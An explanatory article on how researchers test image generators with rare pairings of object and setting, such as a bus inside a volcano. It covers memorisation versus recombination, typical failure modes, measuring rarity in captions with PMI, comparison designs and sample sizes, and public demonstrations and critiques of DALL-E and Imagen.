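# Testing image generators with unusual scenes: what rare combinations of object and setting show about generalisation

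## What a test with unusual scenes is meant to show

People who test image generators, which are models that produce an image from a written description (the prompt), ask for scenes that hardly any photograph shows, such as a bus inside a volcano or a delivery van on the Moon. Present-day generators easily produce a bus on a city street, but so would a program that had stored a few thousand photographs of buses on streets and returned one. Asking for a bus inside a volcano tests whether a generator can do more than that. A model that has learned what buses look like and, from other pictures, what craters look like should be able to put one inside the other, while a model that only returns familiar pictures would have none to return.

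Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) ask in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* whether the impressive results of large generators come from creating new images or from "direct copying and remixing of their training data". Ordinary prompts cannot settle this because, as Lei, Pu and colleagues point out in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026), a model can succeed on a conventional scene by retrieving a pattern that occurred often in training. Researchers are therefore interested in unusual scenes, meaning scenes whose object and setting are each familiar but seldom appear together.

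### How a generator learns and draws

A generator learns from captioned images, most of which its makers collect from the web. Nasr and colleagues studied a version of Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator, that had 890 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, and had learned from 160 million images. That is between five and six parameters per image, too few for the model to have stored every image in full. It did store some of them, however, because the researchers got it to reproduce individual photographs almost exactly.

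A text encoder, which is a separate network, first turns the prompt into a list of numbers. Developers usually train the encoder beforehand, on text or on text matched with images, and it gives similar numbers to descriptions with similar meanings. The generator cannot recover information that the encoder loses. If the encoder produces nearly the same numbers for "a bus in a volcano" and "a volcano in a bus", the generator cannot distinguish the two prompts, however well it draws.

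Most of the generators that researchers have examined closely are diffusion models. In training, software adds random noise to a real image, from a trace to enough to erase the picture, and the model has to predict the noise from the noisy image and the encoded caption. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, with the prompt guiding each step. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt, so a single image is weak evidence about a model.

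Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues (2025) observed in *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* that early steps settle an image's layout, while late steps fill in texture and cannot undo what the early ones fixed. What appears first therefore matters for unusual scenes. When they asked for a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday, night and a moon appeared in the first steps, because the model associates such animals with the dark, and both remained in the final image.

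Other generators include autoregressive models, which build an image piece by piece, predicting each piece from those before it, and unified models, which handle text and images in one network. A prompt for a bus in a volcano can test all of them in the same way, since the test needs only the prompt and the image.

### What counts as new and what counts as a copy

The training distribution is the range of images and captions a model learned from, and how often each kind appears. Any large web collection contains many images of buses on roads and almost none of buses in craters. A scene is out-of-distribution when it is rare in or absent from the training set, so the term is meaningful only in relation to a specific training set.

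It is easy to misjudge whether a scene is rare in a model's training data. *The Matrix* (2024), a paper on a video model that lets a user steer a car through generated worlds, counted driving through indoor rooms as generalisation because its training dataset contained no such rooms. But the model was built on a video generator that had already been trained on other data, which may well have included plenty of rooms. *Make-A-Scene* (Gafni, Polyak and colleagues, 2022) applied "out-of-distribution" to unusual objects and scenarios on which previous generators had failed. This describes difficult prompts, which are not necessarily rare.

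Compositional generalisation means correctly producing a new combination of parts that the model learned in other combinations. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) gives the example of a cat eating sushi with chopsticks, which large generators draw convincingly. It notes that their makers do not publish the training sets, so the models may have seen images of cats eating sushi. A teapot on a mountain is a cleaner case because the training images can be checked. *Compositional Discrete Latent Code for High Fidelity, Productive Diffusion Models* (2025) presents one generated by a model whose training images came from ImageNet, a public collection. The paper reports that ImageNet has no teapots on mountains, and compares the generated image with the five nearest training images.

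Memorisation means reproducing particular training images, or parts of them, closely enough to trace them to their source. Researchers disagree about how close the match must be. Nasr and colleagues require a near-identical picture, so a recognisable portrait of Barack Obama does not count unless a single training photograph matches it. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, count any object, in the foreground or background, that also appears in a training image with at most minor variations. If a model copied the bus from one photograph and the crater from another, the result would count as new under the first definition but as containing two copies under the second.

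### Between copying and recombination

Much of what image generators do lies between copying a whole training picture and recombining elements freely. Somepalli and colleagues found Stable Diffusion images that pieced together memorised foregrounds and backgrounds, and others in which an object was equivalent to one in a training picture without matching it pixel for pixel. Di, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of partial copying in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*. Their software separates each generated image and its nearest training image into foreground and background, compares the parts, and classifies the result as a copy of the whole, of the foreground only, of the background only, or no copy. Over twenty attempts, a single prompt could produce matches to as many as seventeen different training images. The study used 500 prompts that other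 researchers had already found to produce copies, so its figures describe the forms copying takes but can't show how often it happens for prompts in general.

Further along the range, an image cannot be traced to any particular training photograph, but it still reflects the statistics of the training set. Huberman and colleagues note that a prompt for a duck almost always produces water as well, and one for a polar bear produces snow. The water and snow are learned defaults, things a model tends to draw because they were common in training, even when the prompt asks for something else. If the bus in the crater appeared on its own strip of asphalt, the asphalt would be a learned default in an otherwise new picture.

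A single model can also sit at several points on the range from copying to recombining. According to *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025), a model whose training set contains duplicates tends to memorise the duplicated images while it generalises on the rest. In experiments in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), large diffusion models generalised first and started to memorise later in training. Even a model that produces no copies can treat its training images differently. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) reports that diffusion models reconstruct the images they trained on better than unseen ones, and that the gap grows as training goes on. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can yet explain what such models store. Asking whether a model copies or recombines is therefore too coarse, because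 the answer may differ between the bus and the volcano in the same image.

### What each end predicts for the bus

A generator that could only copy whole pictures would respond to a request for a bus inside a volcano with a bus on a road or a volcano seen from outside. A generator that could fully recombine objects and settings would show a recognisable bus inside the crater, at a sensible scale, with the glow of the lava on its panels if there is lava. It would also do this about as often as it produces a good picture of a bus on a street, so one good picture out of forty would not be enough.

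Under partial reuse, the model should often succeed, and its failures should tend towards more usual scenes. Some successes would look like full recombination but actually be collages of copied parts, which can still satisfy the prompt. A correct image of a bus in a volcano therefore makes it very unlikely that the model copied the whole scene, but it may still have copied the bus.

Failures come in a few typical forms.

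**The object goes missing.** Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Dominant vs. Dominated*, asked for a "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster" and always got the castle but rarely a coaster. They collected 300 prompts on which Stable Diffusion 1.4 usually failed in this way, and 85% of them still crossed the threshold for failure on the later model SDXL. Because they chose the prompts for failing, the percentage is a poor guide to how common the problem is. A second experiment gives a clue to its cause. They taught Stable Diffusion new concepts from sets of 120 photographs, some sets more uniform than others. The more uniform the set, the more the new concept tended to displace whatever the prompt paired it with. If that carries over to buses and volcanoes, the one with the more uniform photographs should displace the other.

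**The object's usual setting replaces the requested one.** The prompt "A butterfly is in a bee's hive" often produces a butterfly on a flower. Huberman and colleagues explain this as an indirect conflict, in which butterflies and hives can appear together, but the model associates butterflies with flowers, and the flower leaves no room for the hive. For the bus, a road would replace the requested setting. In a milder version of this failure, the model keeps the requested setting but adds something that wasn't requested. Given pictures of a dog, a single shoe and a forest to combine, the model in *Object-level Visual Prompts for Compositional Image Generation* (2025) added a leg to wear the shoe.

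**The object and setting blend.** For example, the bus has a surface of cooling lava, or the crater has windows. Huberman and colleagues saw such hybrids mostly with an add-on method that alternates between two prompts during denoising, so a hybrid may be due more to the add-on than to the underlying generator.

FLUX, a diffusion model from 2024, produces realistic images by default, but it often switched to a cartoon style for scenes like a kangaroo delivering mail on a bicycle, even when Huberman and colleagues explicitly asked for photorealism. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey, describes a similar drift in driving scenes. As prompts moved further from the training data, the images increasingly included things like tornadoes on top of cars and extraterrestrials crossing the road. The survey attributes this to a scarcity of realistic pictures of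 rare conditions. Whether a cartoon image counts as a failure depends on what is being tested, since a model that draws a cartoon bus in a cartoon volcano has combined the parts correctly and missed only the style.

How much a generator's score drops on unusual scenes depends heavily on which scenes the tester picks. Huberman and colleagues used a language model to score FLUX on a scale from 20 to 100. FLUX scored 93 on simple, ordinary prompts and 79 on Whoops!, a collection of 500 scenes that defy common sense. It scored 44 on a hundred of those scenes that the researchers had picked as especially hard.

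### Five kinds of unusual request

People call many prompts "unusual" or "out-of-distribution" that test quite different things.

A *rare object* is one that seldom or never appears in the model's training data, in any setting. An example is a violin with strings but no bridge. According to *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025), ChatGPT drew the bridge anyway on all three attempts in November 2024 but got the violin right in July 2025. Failure to draw a rare object may only mean that the model hasn't learned a concept it needs. Generators work by merging concepts they have learned, as *The Infinite Index* (2022) argued, so they can't use a concept that appears in neither the training texts nor the training images.

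A *rare pairing* puts a familiar object in a familiar setting where it is seldom found. Examples are the bus in the volcano, the van on the Moon, the teapot on the mountain, a snowman in a desert and a camping tent inside a bedroom. If a model draws buses well and volcanoes well but fails on the two together, the combination is probably the cause. Rare pairings are the main subject here, and the other kinds of scene are included for contrast.

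A *reversed role* keeps the same objects but swaps who does what. A well-known example is a horse riding an astronaut, which reverses the familiar astronaut on a horse. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Image generation*, used it to argue that understanding unusual phrases takes more than simple statistical matching. *T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea by swapping nouns. One prompt puts a girl to the left of a horse, and the other puts the horse to the left of the girl. This tests whether a model uses word order, because a model that ignored it would draw the same picture for both prompts. In the bus and volcano example, the reversed version is the volcano inside the bus, which is a different test from the bus inside the volcano.

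A model has to extrapolate when a prompt asks for a *value outside the trained range*, such as a larger size, a different angle or a higher count than any in training. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained small diffusion models on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels. The models got sizes between the trained ones right 97% of the time, and sizes beyond the range 52% of the time. A prompt for forty buses in a volcano would combine a high count with a rare pairing of object and setting, so it would be hard to tell which one caused a failure.

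A prompt with a *broken law of nature* calls for an image of a world that works differently. Lei and colleagues wrote 1,092 scenarios in three versions each. One version follows real laws, one alters a law and describes the visible result, and one alters the law but leaves the model to work out the result. Every model they tested scored lower when the law was altered. Scores also fell in a separate check that used rarely paired concepts without altering any law, so both difficulties exist and measuring each requires separate prompts. Huang and colleagues deliberately mix uncommon scenes with impossible ones, which makes their benchmark demanding but makes it harder to tell why a model failed on a particular prompt.

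A van on the Moon is physically possible, since a rocket could deliver one. But a tester has to decide beforehand whether a blue sky above it counts as an error. If it does, the prompt tests knowledge of the Moon as well as the ability to combine an object with an unusual setting.

### Why image-quality scores cannot settle it

For years the standard metric for image generators was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A separate network extracts features from a large set of generated images and a set of real ones, and FID measures the distance between the two sets of features. A lower score is better. According to *PALATE* (2025), the older Inception Score mainly reflects the diversity of the generated images. Neither metric measures whether an individual image contains a particular object, such as a bus.

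FID also needs real images for comparison, and there is no set of photographs for a scene such as a bus in a volcano. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), the Google paper that introduced the generator Imagen, used FID for COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, and human raters for DrawBench, a set of more demanding prompts without reference images.

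Even with reference images, FID favours typical ones. The generator in *Re-Imagen* (2022) looks up related pictures before drawing, and it got a better FID when those lookups made its output resemble COCO photographs. Without them, its images were still of high quality but looked less like COCO. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues found in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) that FID fails to reflect how realistic people judge diffusion models' images to be.

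FID's most serious flaw for the present question is that it doesn't distinguish copies from new pictures. In *A Calibrated Memorization Index (MI) for Detecting Training Data Leakage*, Deo, Jia and colleagues (2026) took sets of medical scans and replaced a growing share of them, from 5% to 45%, with scans from the training data. FID improved as that share grew. But copying made FID worse in *From Modes to Memories* (2026), where a model learned from a training set with planted duplicates and about a third of its output consisted of copies. Its FID was 26.46 with the copies, presumably because the same few pictures kept coming back, and 4.70 without them, compared with 3.90 for a normal model. So copying can improve the score when it brings the output closer to the reference images, and worsen it when it makes the output repetitive. A test with the bus needs a person or program to check,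 one image at a time, whether there is a bus, whether there is a volcano, and whether the bus is inside the volcano.

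## How rare a scene is and what to compare it with

To test a model with an unusual scene, such as a bus in a volcano, a tester needs an estimate of how rare the scene was in training and some comparison scenes that share its parts but are less rare. A good picture shows little about generalisation if the model learned from hundreds of similar ones. The comparison scenes help show whether a bad picture is due to the unusual combination or to the model being unable to draw anything inside a volcano.

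### Rare in life and rare in the data

Rare events can still produce many pictures. People have driven on the Moon during only three missions, Apollo 15, 16 and 17, but they photographed their vehicles, and the photographs have circulated for more than fifty years. One published by NASA shows the astronaut David Scott in the Lunar Roving Vehicle, which the agency describes as a "battery powered electric car".

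Science fiction adds examples of lunar vehicles. The 2001: A Space Odyssey Wiki describes the film's "moonbus", a small rocket craft that carries passengers low over the lunar surface, and according to Fantastic Plastic Models, a kit of it was briefly on sale in 1969. Advertising provides a weaker example, in which the words "car" and "moon" appear together but the car does not drive on the Moon. A news article, *Audi Rockets to Super Bowl with Apollo Astronaut-Themed Ad*, describes a commercial in which a retired astronaut drives a sports car under the stars, and Audi's website mentions the first Moon landing and a lunar rover.

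Whether a delivery van on the Moon is a rare scene depends on how broadly the tester defines the object. There are many pictures of vehicles on the Moon, but perhaps none of delivery vans. For a model trained on photographs of lunar rovers, which show wheels on lunar dust under a black sky, drawing the van takes less generalisation than it might seem.

A bus inside a volcano may even be an everyday sight. Diamond Head, in Honolulu, is a volcanic crater about 300,000 years old. It receives more than 3,000 visitors a day and charges $90 for a commercial vehicle with 26 or more passengers, according to *Diamond Head State Monument*, a page by Hawaii's Department of Land and Natural Resources. The department also mentions two vehicle tunnels into the crater, and Hawaii State Parks' *FAQ about Diamond Head State Monument Reservations* gives a time limit for parking inside it.

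Photographs of buses inside Diamond Head, a volcanic crater in Hawaii, would probably do little to help a model draw "a bus inside a volcano". Their captions are more likely to mention Diamond Head than a volcano, and the pictures would show a car park below a ridge. A model could also draw that scene and correctly answer the prompt, so a tester who wants lava should include it in the prompt.

### Measuring rarity with PMI

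The number of captions that mention both a vehicle and a volcano is hard to interpret alone. It could be low because the two seldom go together or because few captions mention volcanoes at all. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two things appear together with how often they would by chance:

PMI(x, y) = ln ( p(x, y) / ( p(x) · p(y) ) )

Here p(x) is the share of captions that mention x, p(y) is the share that mention y, and p(x, y) is the share that mention both. PMI is zero if x and y occur together as often as expected by chance, negative if less often, and positive if more often.

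PMI has no fixed range, which makes it awkward to compare common things with uncommon ones. Normalised PMI (NPMI) divides it by the largest value it could take for a pair with that joint frequency:

NPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) / ( −ln p(x, y) )

NPMI approaches −1 as two things appear together more and more rarely, is 0 if they appear independently, and is 1 if they only ever appear together. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how recognition models cope with objects that appear alongside unexpected ones, used NPMI because some objects in its photographs appear with almost everything and others with almost nothing. A toaster and a microwave have a high NPMI, a toaster and a car have a low one, and a toaster and a giraffe never appear together.

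The following counts are invented, for a training set of 1 billion captions.

| | Vehicle and volcano | Vehicle and Moon |
|---|---|---|
| Captions that mention a vehicle | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Captions that mention the setting | 500,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Captions that mention both | 1,000 | 80,000 |
| Number expected by chance | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| PMI | ln 0.2 = −1.61 | ln 1.6 = +0.47 |
| NPMI | −0.12 | +0.05 |

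The expected number for the volcano scene is 10 million times 500,000, divided by 1 billion, which is 5,000. The actual number is 1,000, so vehicles and volcanoes appear together less often than by chance. Vehicles and the Moon appear together slightly more often than by chance. On these numbers the Moon scene is not rare, and a tester who chose both prompts because they seemed strange would have been wrong about that one.

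Vehicles and volcanoes appear together five times less often than chance would predict, yet their NPMI is only −0.12 because theScale falls very slowly towards its lower limit. If just one caption in the billion mentioned both, NPMI would still be only −0.41. NPMI has no natural cut-off below which a scene counts as unusual, so it is better for ranking scenes within one dataset than for labelling a single scene.

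The absolute number of examples also matters. A thousand captions out of a billion is a tiny share, but a thousand pictures of vehicles at volcanoes might be enough for a model to learn the scene directly, whatever the PMI. A tester should therefore report the raw count alongside the PMI.

### What goes wrong when counting captions

All this assumes that the captions describe what the pictures show, and often they don't. In the National Archives' *Apollo 15 Astronaut James B. Irwin with Lunar Module*, the photograph shows the lunar lander in the centre and the rover on the right, but the official title given there names the lander, the pilot and the flag, not the rover. NASA's *Apollo 15 Mission Image* (2018) describes Scott sitting in the rover, but its title is about a package of scientific experiments. A search of titles for vehicles on the Moon would miss both photographs.

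This happens throughout web data. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 paper, Betker, Goh and colleagues complain that caption writers leave out things like the sink in a kitchen or the stop sign along a pavement. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) attribute such omissions to the ordinary conversational habit of not mentioning what everybody would assume, which is why "green banana" is a more likely phrase than "yellow banana".

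People tend to leave expected settings out of captions. Hardly anyone who photographs a bus on a road writes "on a road", but someone who photographed a bus in a lava field would surely mention the lava. Caption counts should therefore make ordinary pairings look rarer than they are, and understate the difference in frequency between a bus on a road and a bus in a lava field.

Captions can also mention things the picture doesn't show. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, searched the captions of five open datasets for 4,029 concepts and used tagging software to search the images for the same concepts. Depending on the dataset, the two searches found no concept in common for between 5% and 36% of image-caption pairs. The 5% was for LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images from the web, whose makers had already discarded poorly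 matched pairs. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) notes that a low number in its own caption counts may reflect how rare a thing is, which words people use for it, or whether they mention it, and the counts alone don't show which.

One remedy is to count an object only if the caption names it and the tagging software also finds it in the image. Udandarao and colleagues did this, and so did *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025), which notes that the method works only for tangible objects. The method removes false mentions but still misses objects that captions omit, such as the rover in the Apollo photograph. Gairola and colleagues avoided captions by using 117,266 COCO photographs in which people had labelled the objects. These labels are much more reliable, but they cover only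 80 everyday categories, which don't include volcanoes or the Moon.

A search for one name of a concept finds only some of the captions that mention it. In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) note that a sneaker may also be called a "running shoe" or "trainer", and that "ATM" is ten times as frequent in LAION as "cash machine". A search can also return unrelated captions. Searching for tigers, for example, turns up tiger sharks and the golfer Tiger Woods. To address both problems, Parashar and colleagues had a language model list each concept's synonyms, searched for all of them, and then had another language model discard captions that meant something else. They adjusted the definitions until more than 85% of the remaining captions in a small sample were correct.

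The word "Moon" is a poor guide to setting, because most photographs of the Moon show it in the sky. Many of the 80,000 invented captions that mention both a vehicle and the Moon might describe a car under a full moon. Suppose that only 500,000 of the 5 million Moon captions are about the lunar surface, and only 800 of the 80,000 joint captions show a vehicle there. Chance would then produce 5,000 joint captions, PMI would be ln(800/5,000) = ln 0.16 = −1.83, and the Moon scene would be rarer than the volcano scene. Filtering the same captions would therefore reverse the conclusion from the table.

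Even an exact count of how often buses and volcanoes appear together wouldn't show whether the bus was inside the volcano. PMI is symmetric, so a bus in a volcano, a volcano in a bus, and a bus on a coastal road with a volcano on the horizon all get the same score. Counting spatial relations directly is difficult because people seldom write them down. Kamath and colleagues searched LAION-2B, a larger collection of the same kind, for phrases such as "right of", then checked samples by hand to exclude phrases like "right of way". They estimated that only 0.1% of captions express a spatial relation that is visible in the image, while 3.2% contain the word "black".

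A pair that never occurs has no PMI, because zero has no logarithm. Gairola and colleagues put such pairs in a separate group. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, used smoothing, which means adding a small number to every count. Smoothing can mislead when words are uncommon. If two words appear 10,000 times each in 400 million captions, they would be expected to appear together 0.25 times by chance, so a count of zero is unremarkable, whereas it would be striking for the vehicle and the volcano, with 5,000 joint captions expected. For the uncommon pair, adding one to the joint count alone would produce a PMI of ln 4 = +1.39, as if the pair were four times as common as expected by chance. Qu and Xie dropped words with 10,000 mentions or fewer and smoothed the single-word counts as well, which counteracts this.

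### When the training data are closed

Outsiders who test a commercial generator have to count scenes in open datasets and hope that the proportions in its own training data are similar. Some evidence supports this for single concepts. Udandarao and colleagues compared how often each concept appeared in four open datasets, which differed greatly in size and in how their makers had selected the images, and found correlations from 0.63 to 0.97, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But two datasets could agree on how often buses and volcanoes each appear and still differ on how often they appear together. The evidence for pairs is only indirect. Qu and Xie's PMI values from LAION-400M tracked the errors of a recognition model trained on OpenAI's closed data about as well as those of one trained on LAION-400M itself.

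A stand-in dataset such as LAION-400M is probably more accurate for common pairings than for the rare ones that matter here. If a company licensed an archive of film stills for training, or added ten thousand images of vehicles in odd places, the count for buses on streets would hardly change, while the count for buses in volcanoes would multiply. LAION-400M also dates from 2021, before most people had access to image generators, so it contains few of the strange scenes that people have since generated and posted online. A newer model may have learned from some of those.

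The captions may differ too, even where the images are the same. Betker and colleagues trained DALL-E 3 on 95% machine-written captions and 5% original ones. The machine-written captions describe backgrounds and surroundings as well as the main subject, so a count based on the original web captions will understate how often the model was trained on a caption that names both an object and its setting.

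### Separating rarity from plain difficulty

Suppose a tester has established that a bus in a volcano is rare, and the model fails on half its attempts to draw one. The rare pairing may be the cause, but the model may also be unable to draw the inside of a volcano, or may draw buses badly in every setting. A two-by-two comparison separates these explanations. The tester picks one object that belongs in a volcano and one that doesn't, then prompts for each object both in the volcano and in a second setting. The success rates below are invented.

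| | On a road | Inside a volcano | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 95% | 50% | 45 points |
| Boulder | 90% | 75% | 15 points |

The bus on the road shows whether the model can draw a bus at all. The boulder in the volcano shows whether it can draw the inside of a volcano and place something there. Boulders might be easier or harder to draw than buses in general, so the boulder on the road is needed to tell how much of the boulder's 75% is due to the volcano.

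Moving from road to volcano costs the boulder 15 points, which is an estimate of how hard the volcano is. If the bus suffered only from that, it would drop from 95% to 80%. It drops to 50% instead. The extra loss is the interaction:

(50 − 95) − (75 − 90) = −45 + 15 = −30 points

If the boulder had succeeded in the volcano only 50% of the time, its drop would have been 40 points and the interaction −5. The bus would still have scored 50%, but nearly all of its drop would have come from the volcano. A tester who had generated only buses in volcanoes could not have told the two cases apart.

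Gairola and colleagues used part of this design for recognition. They compared photographs of the same object in typical and atypical contexts, which rules out the explanation that the object itself is hard to recognise. The full two-by-two design adds a second object to also rule out that the setting itself is hard.

The boulder is an imperfect comparison. Craters are full of rocks, so a model that ignored the word "boulder" might still pass in the volcano. That would make the volcano look easier than it is and exaggerate the interaction. A hiker or a tent would be a useful additional comparison, since people photograph both in craters and neither appears there by default. Boulders are also fairly uncommon on roads, and if the model does worse on that pairing as a result, the boulder's drop will again be too small. The tester should check the counts for all four pairings, not only for the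 bus in the volcano.

Differences in percentage points can mislead when scores are near 100%. If the bus fell from 99% to 94% and the boulder from 60% to 55%, the interaction would be zero, yet the bus would fail six times as often as before and the boulder only an eighth more often. Whether the pairing mattered would then depend on whether one compares differences or ratios. It is therefore best to choose scenes whose comparison scores are not close to 0% or 100%, and to publish all four rates.

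### How many images, and of what

A success rate from a few images is only a rough estimate. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well; if testers repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a success rate p in n images, the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples than the simple textbook formula, is

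( p + z²/(2n) ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

with z = 1.96. For 16 successes in 20 images, it runs from 58% to 92%. For 160 in 200, which is the same 80%, it runs from 74% to 85%. Ten times as many images make the interval about three times narrower, because the width shrinks with the square root of the number. Udandarao and colleagues generated four images per prompt, which is reasonable for averages over many prompts. For one prompt it would be very little: four successes out of four are compatible with a true rate of 51%.

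Estimating the interaction takes still more images because it combines the uncertainty of four rates. Its margin of error is approximately 1.96 times the square root of the sum of p(1 − p)/n over the four cells. With 20 images in each cell, the interaction of −30 points in the example has a margin of 33 points, so 80 images in total would not be enough to rule out an interaction of zero. With 200 in each cell, the margin falls to about 10.5 points, which is small enough to rule out zero.

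These calculations assume that every image is an independent trial of the question, which isn't true when all the images come from one prompt. If a model draws "a bus inside a volcano" as a bus in front of a volcano, it will tend to do so every time. Two hundred images will then precisely measure how often it makes that mistake, but they won't show how it handles vehicles in volcanoes in general.

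Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per prompt. ρ measures how strongly images from the same prompt succeed or fail together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always). If ρ were 0.5, 200 images of a single prompt would be equivalent to about 2 independent images. The same total would be equivalent to about 36 if it came from 20 prompts with ten images each, and about 133 if it came from 100 prompts with two images each.

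The prompts should vary in wording as well as in content. "A bus inside a volcano", "a coach parked on the floor of a volcanic crater" and "a city bus surrounded by lava in a caldera" describe roughly the same scene, but some of their words are much more common in training data than others. Parashar and colleagues found that recognition improved when they replaced a concept's name with its most frequent synonym, and a generator may be just as sensitive to word choice. Word order could matter too, because Kamath and colleagues note that people usually name the smaller, more movable thing first, as in "a poster above a bed". This makes "a volcano with a bus in it" a less natural caption than "a bus in a volcano". If the model fails on only one of these wordings, the cause is more likely to be the wording than the rarity of the scene.

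With enough prompts, the two-by-two can grow into a grid. Ten objects in ten settings make a hundred pairings, some common and some rare, with each object and each setting appearing ten times. The row averages show how hard each object is, and the column averages show how hard each setting is. The tester can then check whether the pairings that score lower than their row and column averages predict also have low NPMI. Qu and Xie went furthest in this direction in their recognition test, for which they generated 200,000 pairings with one image each. That is a good way to find out whether rarity matters on average, but one image per pairing can't show how reliably a generator draws any particular scene.

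## Public demonstrations and repeated informal trials

The best-known tests with unusual scenes are much simpler than the two-by-two comparison. Developers published striking pictures to show what their models could do, and critics replied with failed ones. A few people kept short lists of prompts and reran them on newer models.

### The avocado armchair and the astronaut

OpenAI announced its first image generator, DALL-E, in January 2021, and its pictures of an armchair in the shape of an avocado became famous. OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021) presented such product designs as evidence that the model could combine unrelated ideas into objects, "some of which are unlikely to exist in the real world". Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) made a similar claim about a tapir made of accordion in the accompanying paper, *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*. They also acknowledged that when they asked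 for a baby hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, the model sometimes put sweaters on both animals or drew a hedgehog walking a smaller hedgehog.

An avocado armchair is a different test from a bus in a volcano because the armchair prompt calls for two things merged into one. A model that tended to blend whatever the prompt named would do well on the armchair and badly on the bus, which should stay distinct from the volcano.

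The published images were also selected. For each caption, OpenAI generated 512 images and displayed the 32 ranked highest by CLIP, a separate model that scores how well an image fits a caption. OpenAI disclosed this and noted that the ranking can have "a dramatic impact on sample quality". If CLIP had ranked the images perfectly, a model that got the armchair right in only 32 of 512 attempts (6.25%) could have filled the whole display with correct armchairs. CLIP's ranking was surely imperfect, so the true rate was probably higher, but the display can't show how much higher. OpenAI also warned that rewording a caption without changing its meaning often resulted in no correct images.

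The pictures also don't show how far the model had gone beyond its training data. Ramesh and colleagues searched that data for copies of standard test images and found about 21% of the COCO validation set in it. They don't mention a similar search for accordion-like animals when they discuss the tapir.

DALL-E 2 followed in April 2022. The lead example on OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page was an astronaut riding a horse, and the page described the model as able to "combine concepts, attributes, and styles". Axios' *This new AI can create realistic images from your text commands* (2022) also used the picture and quoted Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that neural networks "need to master the visual world" to gain a more human-like understanding of it. The astronaut is probably an easier test than it looks, because pictures of people on horses are extremely common and the model can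 keep the familiar pose and change what the rider is wearing.

### The critics' answer

Soon after the launch, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) reported in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* on 14 prompts designed to be difficult, with ten images for each. At least one image was completely right for five of the prompts, but no prompt had all ten right. They argued that the proper measure depends on the use, because an illustrator can pick the best of ten or a hundred images, while a safety-critical application has to meet a much higher standard.

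One prompt described a couple in evening dress caught in heavy rain with no umbrellas. With no style specified, DALL-E 2 produced photographic images, and six of the ten were clearly right. When the prompt specified an oil painting, five of the ten were, but in another run with almost the same wording, only two were. A difference between five and two in ten can easily be chance, so a single run could have given quite a different impression of the model. In the oil paintings that failed, the couple had an umbrella, which looks like a learned default for people in the rain.

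The three could not tell how unusual their prompts were for DALL-E 2, because OpenAI had not released details of the training set. As a rough check, they searched Google Images for three of their proposed captions, then dropped two and changed the third.

Google announced its own generator, Imagen, in May 2022. Marcus (2022), in *Horse rides astronaut*, pointed out that it could draw an astronaut riding a horse but failed on all four published attempts at a horse riding an astronaut. A Google scientist then got the second picture by rewording the prompt. Marcus replied that getting a model to produce a particular picture is different from the model understanding language. He argued that if a model succeeds with one wording and fails with an equally sensible one, it can hardly have understood the latter.

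That is a reasonable argument about language. But asking for a bus in a volcano also tests whether a model can draw the combination at all, and the coaxed picture shows that it can. Marcus agreed that Imagen could draw the scene, and thought the problem lay in the connection between words and images.

Marcus's further claim that the successful rewording disproved the other explanations is less convincing. One of those explanations was that Imagen had learned which arrangements are usual. If it had a strong tendency to put the astronaut on top, it could still follow a very explicit prompt for the reverse but fail when the wording was looser. Measuring how much more often one arrangement appeared than the other would require the training data. Marcus also had no access to Imagen, and called the analysis "science from the tea leaves" that Google had chosen to share.

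### Davis's repeated trials

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University and one of the three critics of DALL-E 2, has kept the prompts and run them again, which is more useful than only collecting failures. In *DALL-E is really lousy at body parts and object-parts*, Davis (2022) tried ten prompts, including a rabbit with four ears, an airplane with eagles' wings and a table whose glass top rests on open umbrellas. Marcus had tried seven others a month earlier, such as a bicycle with no wheels. DALL-E 2 succeeded on only one of these 17 prompts, a table with a glass top and wooden legs, which it got right in two of four images.

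In November 2024, Marcus and Davis gave the same 17 prompts to ChatGPT, which then used DALL-E 3. They allowed up to three attempts per prompt, explaining what was wrong with the image before each retry (Marcus and Davis, 2024). They counted 13 failures. Davis's notes on the individual prompts, in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, mark five as solved, which would leave 12. When Davis repeated the trial in July 2025, the summary gave the number of failures in the 2024 trial as 11.

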